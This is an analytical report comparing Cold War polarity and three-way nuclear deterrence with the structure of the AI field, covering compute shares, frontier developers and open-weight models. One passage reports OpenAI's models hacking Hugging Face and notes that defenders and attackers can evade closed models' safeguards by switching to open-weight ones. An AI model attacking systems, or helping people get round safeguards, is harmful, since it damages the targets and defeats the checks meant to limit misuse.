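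He measured power polarity by capabilities, calling the system bipolar if the two strongest states held more than half of the major powers' combined total. He measured cluster polarity by alliances, treating a group of states as a bloc if every member had a defence pact with every other member. He added the number of blocs to the number of major powers outside any bloc, then divided by the total number of major powers, so a low value means the powers are gathering into a few camps. If three of five powers form a bloc and the other two stay separate, the index is 3/5, or 0.6. If those two also ally with each other, it falls to 0.4.

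The two kinds of polarity were almost unrelated. The correlation between them was 0.01 on one measure of power and 0.12 on another, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Wayman classed the system as having many powers 34 percent of the time, and 27 percent of the major powers' wars began in those years. Wars were therefore slightly rarer with many powers, though the difference could be due to chance. But three-quarters of the wars that began under many powers were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of those that began under two dominant powers were small. This gap narrowed when he moved the cutoffs between categories, but it did not reverse.

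This counts against the simplest argument for two powers, that fewer pairs means fewer wars. It fits the argument about allies better, since a state that doesn't depend on its allies can let their wars stay local. However, Wayman's cut-off for bipolarity is loose. Five powers with 30, 22, 18, 16 and 14 percent of the total would count as bipolar because the top two hold 52 percent, but they would look nothing like the Cold War. He came closer to testing whether concentrated power limits wars than whether two superpowers do.

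The results for camps were less consistent. In the twentieth century, shifts towards looser alignments were followed by less war, with a correlation of −0.56 between the two changes. In the nineteenth century, by contrast, blocs tended to break up before wars. Wayman suggests that rising hostility may have made war more likely while also prompting governments to leave their blocs and keep their options open, but he had no measure of hostility to test this.

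Tight alliances do not explain both world wars. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz notes that many historians blame the first on two closely matched coalitions and the second on the failure of some states to unite against a coalition.

Even the −0.56 correlation accounts for only about 31 percent of the variation (0.56 squared), and the study uses only about thirty readings. Findings also depend heavily on how researchers count camps. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita found that more camps were associated with more war in the twentieth century, but he counted groups among all states. By his method, a grouping of Finland and Mongolia in 1960 added as many opportunities for interaction as NATO did. The 1950s were among the four decades with the most camps on his measure, but the most divided into two on Wayman's. Since the superpowers led that division, counting only major powers seems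 the better guide to the risk of a major war.

Haas compared regional systems in Europe, Asia and Hawaii and concluded that systems with two powers have fewer but longer wars. Wayman later found roughly the reverse. He thinks Haas may have classified his cases by impression, without separating power from alliances.

### Europe around 1500 and after 1815

A better comparison would look at the same region shortly before and after it changed from many powers to two. Ted Hopf (1991), in *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War*, found such a case in Europe between 1495 and 1559. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* gives 1521 as Hopf's dividing line, with many powers competing before that year and two afterwards. Hopf criticized Waltz for relying on only three cases, the many-power systems before each world war and the two-power Cold War, and for not considering other explanations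 for the difference.

If two powers were inherently safer, Europe should have become noticeably calmer after 1521, but Hopf found that it did not. *Polarity and International Stability*, a later exchange between Midlarsky and Hopf (1993), describes Europe as only marginally more stable after that date.

Hopf's explanation is that the balance between attack and defence stayed about the same. His definition of that balance includes the available military technology, how easily a conqueror can use captured resources for further conquests, and what leaders believe about strategy. Christensen and Snyder also needed beliefs about attack and defence to explain why states behaved differently before the First World War than before the Second. But *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* points out that scholars drew most of their ideas about attack and defence from the First World War and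 then used the same war as their main test. So Hopf's alternative had also had few independent tests.

Manus Midlarsky offered another explanation, that the effect of the number of powers depends on the scarcity of the things they want. He used it to account for Hopf's result and for the growth of conflict among many powers in the early seventeenth and twentieth centuries. In reply, Hopf allowed that the two explanations might be compatible. If they are, the number of powers has no fixed effect, and may matter a great deal in one period and very little in another.

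Hopf's study covers a single change in a distant period, so it cannot show that having two powers never helps. It does weaken the claim that two powers are always safer than many.

There is also evidence that many powers can keep the peace for a long time. Mearsheimer acknowledges that Europe had no major war from 1815 to 1853 or from 1871 to 1914. These periods of 38 and 43 years were nearly as long as the Cold War peace, which had lasted 45 years when he wrote. He replies that relations got worse towards the end of both earlier periods, whereas the Cold War became steadily calmer. He attributes the earlier peace mainly to equality, since for most of that time no state was strong enough to try to dominate the continent. This is plausible, but it implies that equality among the powers can matter more than their number. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* describes the emerging distribution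 of power as "unbalanced multipolarity", a system with many powers of unequal strength.

Researchers disagree even about which systems had two powers and which had many. Mearsheimer treats the rivalry of Athens and Sparta as an apparent two-power system that ended in war. Wayman counts it as a system of many powers, because both cities depended on coalitions. Athens could not let Corinth take Corcyra's navy, and Sparta could not let Corinth, its wealthy ally, be defeated. On that reading, the war resembles the one that began in 1914. Motin (2024) finds no system of exactly three powers in the modern era.

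### The two-power peace was also a nuclear peace

Mearsheimer concedes that no study settles the question. His main evidence is Europe's long peace, which coincides perfectly with two powers, rough military equality and nuclear weapons. But all three arrived at about the same time after 1945, so their effects are hard to tell apart. He also thinks a decline in extreme nationalism helped keep the peace. To separate the effect of the number of powers from that of nuclear weapons, one would want a long record of each combination of the two.

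| | No mutual nuclear vulnerability | Mutual nuclear vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Two powers** | Europe from 1521 to 1559, in Hopf's classification: little or no safer than before | The Cold War: no direct war between the superpowers |
| **Many powers** | Europe for most of its history until 1945: long periods of peace, and general wars | No comparably long record |

The two explanations are especially hard to separate because nuclear weapons have several of the effects attributed to having only two powers. Mearsheimer argues that arsenals able to survive an attack make states more equal, because a state with a small one can deter a state with a much larger one. They also make strength easier to judge, because extra weapons add little once a country can destroy its rival. Misjudging who will join a coalition, Waltz's main worry about many powers, also matters less, because one more member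 rarely changes the outcome of a nuclear war.

Mearsheimer partly credits the calm after 1963 to the two sides having learned each other's limits. But in the early 1960s the United States was also building the missile silos and submarines that McNamara described in 1967. Both the learning and the weapons would predict a calmer rivalry from about then, so the timing also does little to distinguish between the two explanations.

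It is also easy to give nuclear weapons too much credit. Two nuclear powers that back away from a confrontation may never have wanted a war, but *Deterrence and the Arms Race* warns that it is very tempting to assume fear of retaliation stopped them.

Wayman's data make it possible to partly separate the effect of bipolarity from that of nuclear weapons. About 100 of his 150 years count as bipolar, and at most 20 of those fall after 1945, so nuclear weapons cannot explain why wars were usually smaller in most of the bipolar years. Together with Hopf's result, this suggests that concentrated power may limit the size of wars but does little to prevent them. Bipolarity alone therefore probably does not explain why the superpowers never fought each other. Nuclear weapons may have been enough to keep the peace, or it may have depended on both.

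### What each explanation would mean for AI

If having two powers did keep the peace, the number of leading AI actors matters in its own right. Governments would have a reason to limit who reaches the frontier, or to merge projects, even if this somewhat reduced competition. Copeland's warning would also apply, because an AI power that saw the other about to overtake it would have only one rival to stop.

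If instead the weapons kept the peace, safety would depend on whether each actor expects a bid for dominance to bring harm it can't escape, as each superpower expected retaliation. Several AI powers with that expectation might be reasonably safe, while two that lacked it would have little reason to take comfort from the Cold War. Europe after 1521 might be a better guide to their prospects. Hendrycks and colleagues in effect take this view with MAIM, which replaces retaliation with sabotage.

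If both were needed, fixing one problem would still leave AI less safe than the superpower rivalry was. Mearsheimer took this view of Europe in 1990. The best future he could see for the continent without the superpowers was a carefully managed spread of nuclear weapons, and he still expected it to be more dangerous than the Cold War. He wanted Germany to have a secure nuclear deterrent and the spread to stop there. Governments that wanted the same combination for AI would have to let some rivals become strong enough to deter one another, hold everyone else back, and agree on who belonged in which group.

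## What happens to nuclear deterrence with three powers

China's nuclear build-up is increasing the number of major nuclear powers without changing the type of weapon. It is therefore about the closest thing to an experiment on whether bipolarity or nuclear weapons kept the Cold War peace, but it has barely begun, and China is still well behind the United States and Russia.

### The three arsenals after New START

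Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate the size of nuclear arsenals as of January 2026 in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. The stockpile includes every usable warhead, and deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| Country | Stockpile | Deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 |
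| China | 620 | perhaps 34 |
| France | 290 | 280 |
| Britain | 225 | 120 |
| India | 190 | perhaps 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | none |

The US Defense Department expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Even then, China would have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States, according to defence-industry.eu's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*.

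China is hardly a third pole by number of warheads, but American planners now worry about fighting China and Russia at once. *Optimal Deterrence*, by the nuclear analyst James Acton, explains that the United States used to build its force for a war with Russia and treat China as "a lesser included case".

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and did not count shorter-range weapons. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. In September 2025 it offered to keep to the main limits for a year after the treaty ended, but the United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, which also ended the official figures on both forces.

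President Trump wanted a new agreement that included China. On 19 November 2026 he met Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where the three announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals. Xi did leave out China's usual condition that the other two must first make deep cuts, which may make talks on limits slightly more likely. However, the three countries have held nuclear talks with Britain and France since 2010, and the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) finds that those talks have produced no tangible results.

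### Why parity fails with three

American and Soviet negotiators aimed for parity, meaning forces of roughly equal size. Two powers can match each other at any level, whether 100 warheads or 10,000.

Suppose three powers have arsenals A, B and C, and each wants to match the other two combined in case they join forces. The first needs A ≥ B + C, and the second needs B ≥ A + C. Adding these gives A + B ≥ A + B + 2C, which is possible only if C is zero. So two of the powers can meet this standard only if the third disarms.

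If all three powers start at New START's ceiling of 1,550 warheads and take turns building enough to match the other two combined, the first goes to 3,100. The second then needs 4,650 and the third 7,750. On its next turn, the first needs 12,400, eight times what it started with, and it still won't have parity for long. Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age* also describes the powers continually seeking parity and never reaching it.

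A treaty could set an equal ceiling of 1,550 warheads for each power, but each would then face 3,100 if the other two combined. Acton thinks the United States could not accept this while its plans call for attacking Russian and Chinese nuclear forces simultaneously, and that neither Russia nor China would sign a treaty that gave the United States a higher ceiling.

Parity would be possible again if Russia and China counted as one side. The United States could then have 3,100 warheads to their 1,550 each. But Russia and China would still have separate governments, and each would see an American force twice the size of its own.

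The powers also disagree about whose weapons to count. In Averre (2026), *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired Russian general who ran his defence ministry's treaty directorate, says Russia wants to deter the United States, Britain and France; the United States wants to deter Russia and China; and China wants to deter the United States and India. If China joins a treaty, Buzhinsky wants Britain, France, India and Pakistan in it too. In the Cold War, each superpower mainly wanted to deter the other, which made it much easier to ignore everyone else.

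### A secure second strike for each

A country can have a secure second strike without matching its rivals' arsenals, so three powers can all have one at once. Suppose each hides 800 warheads on submarines that neither rival can find. Each can then devastate both of the others, and no country's hidden submarines make another's less safe.

The Hudson Institute is less optimistic. It starts from McNamara's figure of 400 surviving weapons for assured destruction. If China attacked and the United States fired all 400 in return, it would have none left to deter Russia. The United States would therefore need 800 surviving weapons, and arguably an arsenal of 3,100 instead of 1,550.

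That doubling assumes that the same share of weapons survives, about 26 percent. If 52 percent survived, 1,550 weapons would be enough. The first 400 survivors also deter both rivals until the United States fires them, so the second 400 are insurance for the period after a nuclear war has started. That insurance may be worth having, but it requires another 400 survivors for each additional rival, whereas three powers cannot all match their rivals' combined arsenals.

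Much depends on how many warheads it takes to deter a rival. By Kristensen and Korda's figures, an American missile submarine carries about 80 to 100 warheads, so 800 warheads, or 400 for each rival, would fill eight to ten of the twelve boats that normally have missiles. The National Interest's *America Must Prepare for the Coming Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* says that hitting back at one rival while still deterring the other shouldn't be a problem, because the submarines remain undetectable. That claim is easier to accept if far fewer than 400 warheads would deter each rival. China relied on a few hundred in total for decades, and Trump said before the Shenzhen meeting that "you only need about ten".

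The forces each country needs would also differ. The Hudson Institute points out that Russia would have to threaten two rivals with much larger populations, so it might want the largest force. That would make a treaty with equal limits harder to reach, but all three countries could still have secure forces.

### Whether three powers will race

Analysts disagree about whether the United States needs more weapons now that it has two major nuclear rivals. Greg Weaver, writing for the Atlantic Council, concludes that the country may need more than 1,550 deployed warheads to deter both. In *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia*, Glaser, Acton and Fetter (2023) argue for changing American strategy instead of enlarging the arsenal.

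The effect of a third nuclear power depends mainly on what the weapons are for. The United States aims many of its weapons at its rivals' nuclear forces, a policy called counterforce, so every new enemy launcher is a new target. For example, satellite images in 2021 revealed 230 new missile silos under construction in western China. If American planners assigned two warheads to each, they would need 460 more, even if many of the silos stayed empty. China and Russia would see those extra warheads as a threat to their ability to retaliate, and would build more of their own. The Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023) says that planning for counterforce alone would likely lead to a three-party arms race.

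Acton wants the United States to give up counterforce and aim at conventional forces and war industry instead. He argues that the U.S. arsenal can already survive an attack by any combination of adversaries and do unacceptable damage in return. Supporters of counterforce reply that it could limit the damage in a nuclear war, which makes an American promise to risk nuclear war for an ally more believable. Acton answers that the other side's weapons are too hard to destroy for counterforce to help much.

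He seems right that counterforce makes a third power far more expensive to deal with. But *In Denial?*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs exchange on this dispute, includes the objection that China and Russia are the ones expanding their arsenals and adding new kinds of weapon. If the United States dropped counterforce, that would remove one of their reasons for doing so but leave others, such as Trump's planned "Golden Dome" missile shield.

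There is not much of an arms race so far. The Atlantic Council's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (2022) found some signs of action and reaction among the United States, Russia and China, but attributed most of their decisions to other motives. Warhead counts are mostly consistent with that finding. China's operational arsenal grew from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024, by American estimates, while the American stockpile hardly changed.

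This is weaker evidence than it looks, because New START still limited American deployments for that whole period. Acton estimates that the United States could now deploy about 1,000 more warheads from its reserve fairly quickly. Further large increases would probably have to wait until the 2040s, because the new American land-based missile is years late and 81 percent over budget. If a race comes, it will be slow, and it may take a decade to see which side was right.

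### The three-person duel

Game theorists use a three-person duel, or "truel", to study how a third player changes the incentive to shoot first. *Quantum two and three person duels* describes an ordinary version before the quantum ones. Alice hits her target one time in three, Bob hits two times in three, and Charles never misses. They take turns firing in that order, and each wants to be the last one alive.

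With only one opponent, Alice should obviously shoot. With two, she does best to fire into the air.

| Alice's first shot | Her chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Into the air | 25/63, or 40% |
| At Charles | 59/189, or 31% |
| At Bob | 50/189, or 26% |

If Alice wastes her shot, Bob fires at Charles, the opponent he least wants to face alone. He has a 2/3 chance of killing Charles, which would leave Alice with the first shot in a duel with Bob. She wins that duel with probability p = 1/3 + (2/9)p, where 2/9 is the chance that both miss and start again, so p is 3/7. If Bob misses Charles, Charles kills him, and Alice has one shot at Charles with a 1/3 chance of hitting. Her overall chance of surviving is (2/3 × 3/7) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 25/63. If she killed Charles with her first shot, Bob would get the first shot at her, and her chance would fall to 1/7.

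The third player gives Alice a reason to wait, but Bob still shoots at his first opportunity. Their chances of surviving are 40 percent for Alice, 38 percent for Bob and 22 percent for Charles, the perfect shot. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* finds a similar pattern in much of the earlier research, where the two best shots fire at each other and the worst shot usually has the best odds unless the gaps in skill are very large.

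The model is misleading about nuclear weapons because players who are killed in it can't shoot back. Suppose instead that anyone who is fired at gets one return shot, even if the first shot kills them. Bob is then certain to die if he fires at Charles, whether he hits or not. If he and the others all hold their fire, he lives. A return shot would restrain Bob in the same way if Charles were his only opponent, so his restraint depends much more on retaliation than on the number of players.

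The gunfighters would also each rather be the sole survivor than have everyone live, a preference few governments would share. Small changes to the rules can change the result. Brams and Kilgour (1998), in *Backward induction is not robust*, show that it can depend on whether the number of rounds is odd or even. Alice's 40 percent is therefore little reassurance to a strategist who doesn't know how many rounds a nuclear crisis will last.

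The three real powers also don't align as the model would predict. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, published in India's World, summarises a 2026 article in which Mearsheimer ranks the United States first among the great powers, China a close second and Russia third. He would expect Russia and the United States to work together against China, and treats Russia's alignment with China as an anomaly.

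The duel does help with one real problem, which is how many warheads an attacker would have left to face the third power. All 400 American land-based missiles carry a single warhead. An attacker who aimed two warheads at each silo would use 800 to destroy 400, while the third power would have used none. A third power therefore makes such a strike even less attractive. But if each missile carried ten warheads, the same 800 would destroy 4,000. When a strike would destroy more warheads than it uses, a third power can increase the danger, because the victim would be weaker against both rivals and so has more reason to fire before it loses its missiles. Putting several warheads on each silo missile is thus particularly dangerous with three powers. Kristensen and Korda don't think China has done this in its new silo fields.

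### China, India and Pakistan

China's nuclear arsenal also influences India's, which in turn influences Pakistan's. Over the past decade, India has put more of its effort into longer-range weapons that appear aimed at China, though its rivalry with Pakistan still shapes its plans. The Hudson Institute expects that a larger Chinese force would lead India to build more weapons, and that Pakistan may then do the same.

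If the United States added 1,000 warheads and each country down the chain added half as many as the one before it, China would add 500, India 250 and Pakistan 125. India's arsenal would more than double because of a U.S. decision that had nothing to do with India.

In practice, the links seem weaker than this. During 2025, China's stockpile grew by about 20 warheads and India's by about 10, while Pakistan's stayed level. One year is too short to rule out a delayed response, and Kristensen and Korda expect Pakistan's arsenal to grow over the next decade.

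The chain of rivalries makes separate two-party treaties hard. India can't easily promise Pakistan a low ceiling, because it also wants weapons against China, and China has to consider the United States. A low ceiling for the top three would also make it easier for India or Pakistan to catch up. The Hudson Institute suggests that three much larger arsenals, perhaps 6,000 deployed warheads each, might discourage newcomers, but this would be very expensive and dangerous.

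India and Pakistan also show that a nuclear rivalry between only two states does not always prevent fighting. In May 2025 India used conventional weapons to strike Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. Both governments deliberately kept the conflict conventional, but striking such bases is a risky test of the other side's restraint.

### What depended on the number two

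Parity most clearly depended on there being only two powers. The superpowers could base their treaties on the simple formula of equal ceilings, but no formula works as well for three powers when each fears that the other two will combine against it. A build-up was also easier to interpret with two powers. The Soviet Union could assume that most American missiles were aimed at it, whereas China can't tell how many of any new American warheads are meant for Russia. Retaliation also depends on knowing who attacked. A large attack on the United States in 1975 could only have been Soviet, but one from submarines in 2035 might take longer to trace.

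A government that expects to lose its cities in retaliation has good reason not to attack, however many rivals it has. Three nuclear powers can therefore probably deter deliberate attacks on one another about as well as two could, as long as their forces can survive a first strike. But three powers are likely to find it harder to agree on arms limits, and they are more likely to misread a crisis.

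Survival mostly means staying hidden, which AI could make harder or easier. The Modern War Institute says very advanced AI might find submarines from their wakes or from tiny temperature changes in the sea. It might also help hide them, such as by running underwater drones that imitate a submarine. The institute expects any lead in this contest to be short and hard to judge. If one power learned to find the others' submarines, that would undermine the part of nuclear deterrence that works with three powers as well as with two.

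## How many poles the AI field has

Waltz counted only consequential actors as poles, meaning those whose choices the rest have to take into account. He compared counting great powers with counting the firms in a market, where an economist can call an industry an oligopoly even if it also has hundreds of small firms. The AI field could therefore have few poles even though dozens of organisations train large AI models.

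At least three kinds of actor hold part of the capability in AI. Governments control territory and the chip trade. Frontier developers, the organisations able to train models at or near the best current capability, control the leading models. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters for others to download and modify.

### Two states with very unequal computing power

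The clearest figures on states are for compute, the specialised chips and computing time needed to train and run models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries combined account for the remaining 18 percent or so.

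Smuggling makes China's 10 percent share uncertain. Epoch's median estimate is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, which would be roughly a third of China's compute. The true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. But even if the 10 percent figure excludes all of these chips, adding the median estimate would only raise China's share to about 15 percent.

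China's own chip industry is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch expects the Chinese manufacturer Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

On these numbers, AI looks unipolar. China has about 14 percent as much compute as the United States, putting it even further behind than it is in nuclear warheads. Wayman's test for bipolarity doesn't help here because the United States alone holds more than half of the total.

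The models are much closer in capability. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could be up to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

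Other reports give the gap as a small percentage, which is compatible with a lag of several months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford University's figure of 2.7 percent, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, says around 3 percent. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same week, scores 158.2, about 4 percent higher, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 five months earlier. The lag in months is more useful because it shows roughly how long a leader would have to use an advantage.

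China has a seventh of America's compute, and its models are seven or eight months behind, but it is still a consequential actor. The American government plans around it, and much of US chip export policy exists to slow it down. China therefore meets the definition of a pole, though it is a weaker one in AI than the Soviet Union was in nuclear weapons.

No third state comes close to the two leaders. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that AI may become multipolar as governments spend more on defence and try to depend less on foreign suppliers. It points to growing military and dual-use AI industries in the European Union, Israel, South Korea, Britain and Ukraine. But it distinguishes the race to build the most advanced AI from the races to spread it through the economy and to find uses for it, and it expects smaller countries to do better in the last two. Many countries could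 therefore sell AI successfully even if only two are at the frontier.

Chip suppliers are harder to classify because everyone has to plan around them. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a semiconductor supply shock, such as a crisis over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A supplier can hold others back, but it has no frontier model of its own and needs its government's permission to export, so it is more a source of leverage for a pole than a pole itself.

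### Three leading companies, or five, or dozens

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among three companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. November 2026 scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, support this. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 62 points and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than OpenAI's previous top model, so a single update can add more points than the gap between second and third place.

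The order of the leading developers depends on the test, and no American developer has a lead that looks safe for even a year. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. One generation earlier, OpenAI led Anthropic 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed 164 to 167 on software engineering, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

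Counting by compute gives a longer list. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest American developers were using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute in use, in millions of H100 equivalents | 90 percent range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
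| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind together have 54 percent, so these five developers would count as bipolar under Wayman's loose cut-off. But the two supposed poles don't include Anthropic, whose model topped the ranking eleven months later. And the field would not count as bipolar if Chinese developers together used more than about 525,000 H100 equivalents. They may well have used that many, since Epoch's smuggling estimate implies that China had around two million in total, although Chinese companies also need chips for other things.

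These figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025. According to Epoch's *Leading AI companies*, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google TPU chips equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. A ranking of AI developers might not last two years, while the Cold War had the same two superpowers for over forty.

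Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent what they need. Anthropic rents some of its compute from SpaceX, whose AI division is on the list above. A developer that depends on a competitor's computers has little of the self-reliance that Waltz valued in the superpowers.

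In China, the poles are almost impossible to count. Gul names more than a dozen companies that have their own families of models, and several of these companies have unlikely backgrounds. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. The food-delivery company Meituan entered in June 2026 with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of the month the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Popularity on a marketplace depends heavily on price, so this ranking does not put Meituan at the frontier. Still, newcomers can evidently enter just behind the frontier, although Waltz expected the cost of competing with large established firms to keep them out.

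Gul sees the large number of Chinese developers as a strength because China would keep its place even if one or two failed badly. That also suggests that no single Chinese developer is a pole. If DeepSeek closed, the American government and American companies would barely change their plans.

The American leaders may not pass the same test. If OpenAI closed, Anthropic and Google would still have models about as good, and the race would continue. The nuclear arms race would not have continued without the Soviet Union. However, the test only measures whether a developer is replaceable as a source of progress. Any one of the three could also cause a disaster with a badly controlled system, even if the other two were careful. A count of the developers that could cause such a disaster would therefore include all three, as well as Meta, SpaceXAI and the better Chinese developers.

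### Everyone who can download a model

Open-weight models add an unknown number of actors. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to five months on a set of hacking tasks in 2026, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 evaluations. In October, Epoch put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

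Open-weight models trail by more in a newer ranking. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Moonshot had not yet released the weights of that model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the best models that anyone could download were 26 points behind. The company changed the test as well as the models, and 60 percent of the new index uses private questions or answers. Developers can't train on private questions, so one plausible explanation is that the older public tests made open-weight models look better than they were. Lags measured on public tests may be too short for the same reason.

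Downloading an open-weight model does not make someone a pole. Users can run and modify the model, but very few could train its successor, and large models also need a lot of hardware to run well. Nobody knows how many such users there are. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

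Still, they can matter to the poles. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used an open-weight model from China (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). An attacker could also get around safeguards by switching to an open-weight model.

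Whether these users belong in the count depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from being ahead, for example because the leader can use its AI to improve its AI faster than anyone else, a model six months behind hardly matters, and the count is two states or a few companies. If it comes from what a model can do, such as finding weaknesses in software, these users count too, because most of what only three companies can do in December will be available to very many people by the following summer. In that case, an agreement among the leaders would delay the danger by some months, unless it also covered what developers publish.

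### Many firms in two camps

Wayman's two kinds of polarity help sort out these totals. By power polarity, AI has two unequal states or, counting companies, three to five leading American ones and many Chinese ones. By cluster polarity, the obvious answer is two camps.

That answer assumes that companies under one government form a bloc. On that assumption, the five American developers in the table and three from China, say DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, make two blocs among eight members. Wayman's index is then 2/8, or 0.25, which would mean very tight camps. But Wayman's blocs rested on defence pacts, and AI companies have no such pacts with each other. By that rule there are no blocs, so each company counts separately and the index is 8/8, or 1, the loosest possible.

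A shared government binds companies more firmly than an alliance binds states in one respect, because the companies can't easily leave. Italy was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary before the First World War, but it stayed neutral in 1914 and joined the other side in 1915. Anthropic could hardly switch sides like that. In other respects the bond between companies is much weaker. OpenAI has no duty to help Google, and it gains customers if Google does badly.

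Business ties also cross between the camps, whereas the superpowers' economies never depended on each other's weapons industries in this way. The House Homeland Security Committee says that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that some American firms help supply the data on which Chinese developers train. The committee was arguing for tougher policy, so it had reason to play down what Chinese developers achieved by themselves. But it also found that American businesses rely on Chinese models, which points to dependence in the opposite direction.

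The field is probably best summarized as "many firms in two national camps", as long as "camp" refers to who can give a company orders, not who will come to its aid. The accuracy of that description depends on whether governments can actually give those orders.

### Whether a firm can be a pole

Waltz likened states to firms, but he saw a basic difference between them. Firms, unlike states, compete under a government that can enforce contracts, break up monopolies and stop violence. He also ranked states by a combination of population and territory, resources, economic capability, military strength, political stability and competence. An AI company has no territory or army, so by Waltz's standards it could not be a great power, however good its models were.

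A looser definition counts as a pole any actor that all the others must plan around. A company might qualify if its government had the legal authority to control it but could not or would not use that authority. Three events in the autumn of 2026 show how much control governments have in practice.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets it exclude the company from its contracts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the dispute began when Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes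 in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that in August a federal court in California had struck down a parallel designation, made under a different law, as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

This is what Waltz meant by competing under law. Anthropic sued its government, and judges decided who was right. The Soviet Union could not have taken the United States to a court that both had to obey. But the case also shows the limits of the government's power. Punishing Anthropic did not get the government the unrestricted use it had asked for. The company also remained at the frontier after the ruling, and its new model led the Artificial Analysis ranking less than two months later. The majority also accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That argument makes sense only if a developer keeps real control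 over a system after the military starts using it.

On 16 October, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access to them through websites and apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt, open-source exports would get simpler licensing, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

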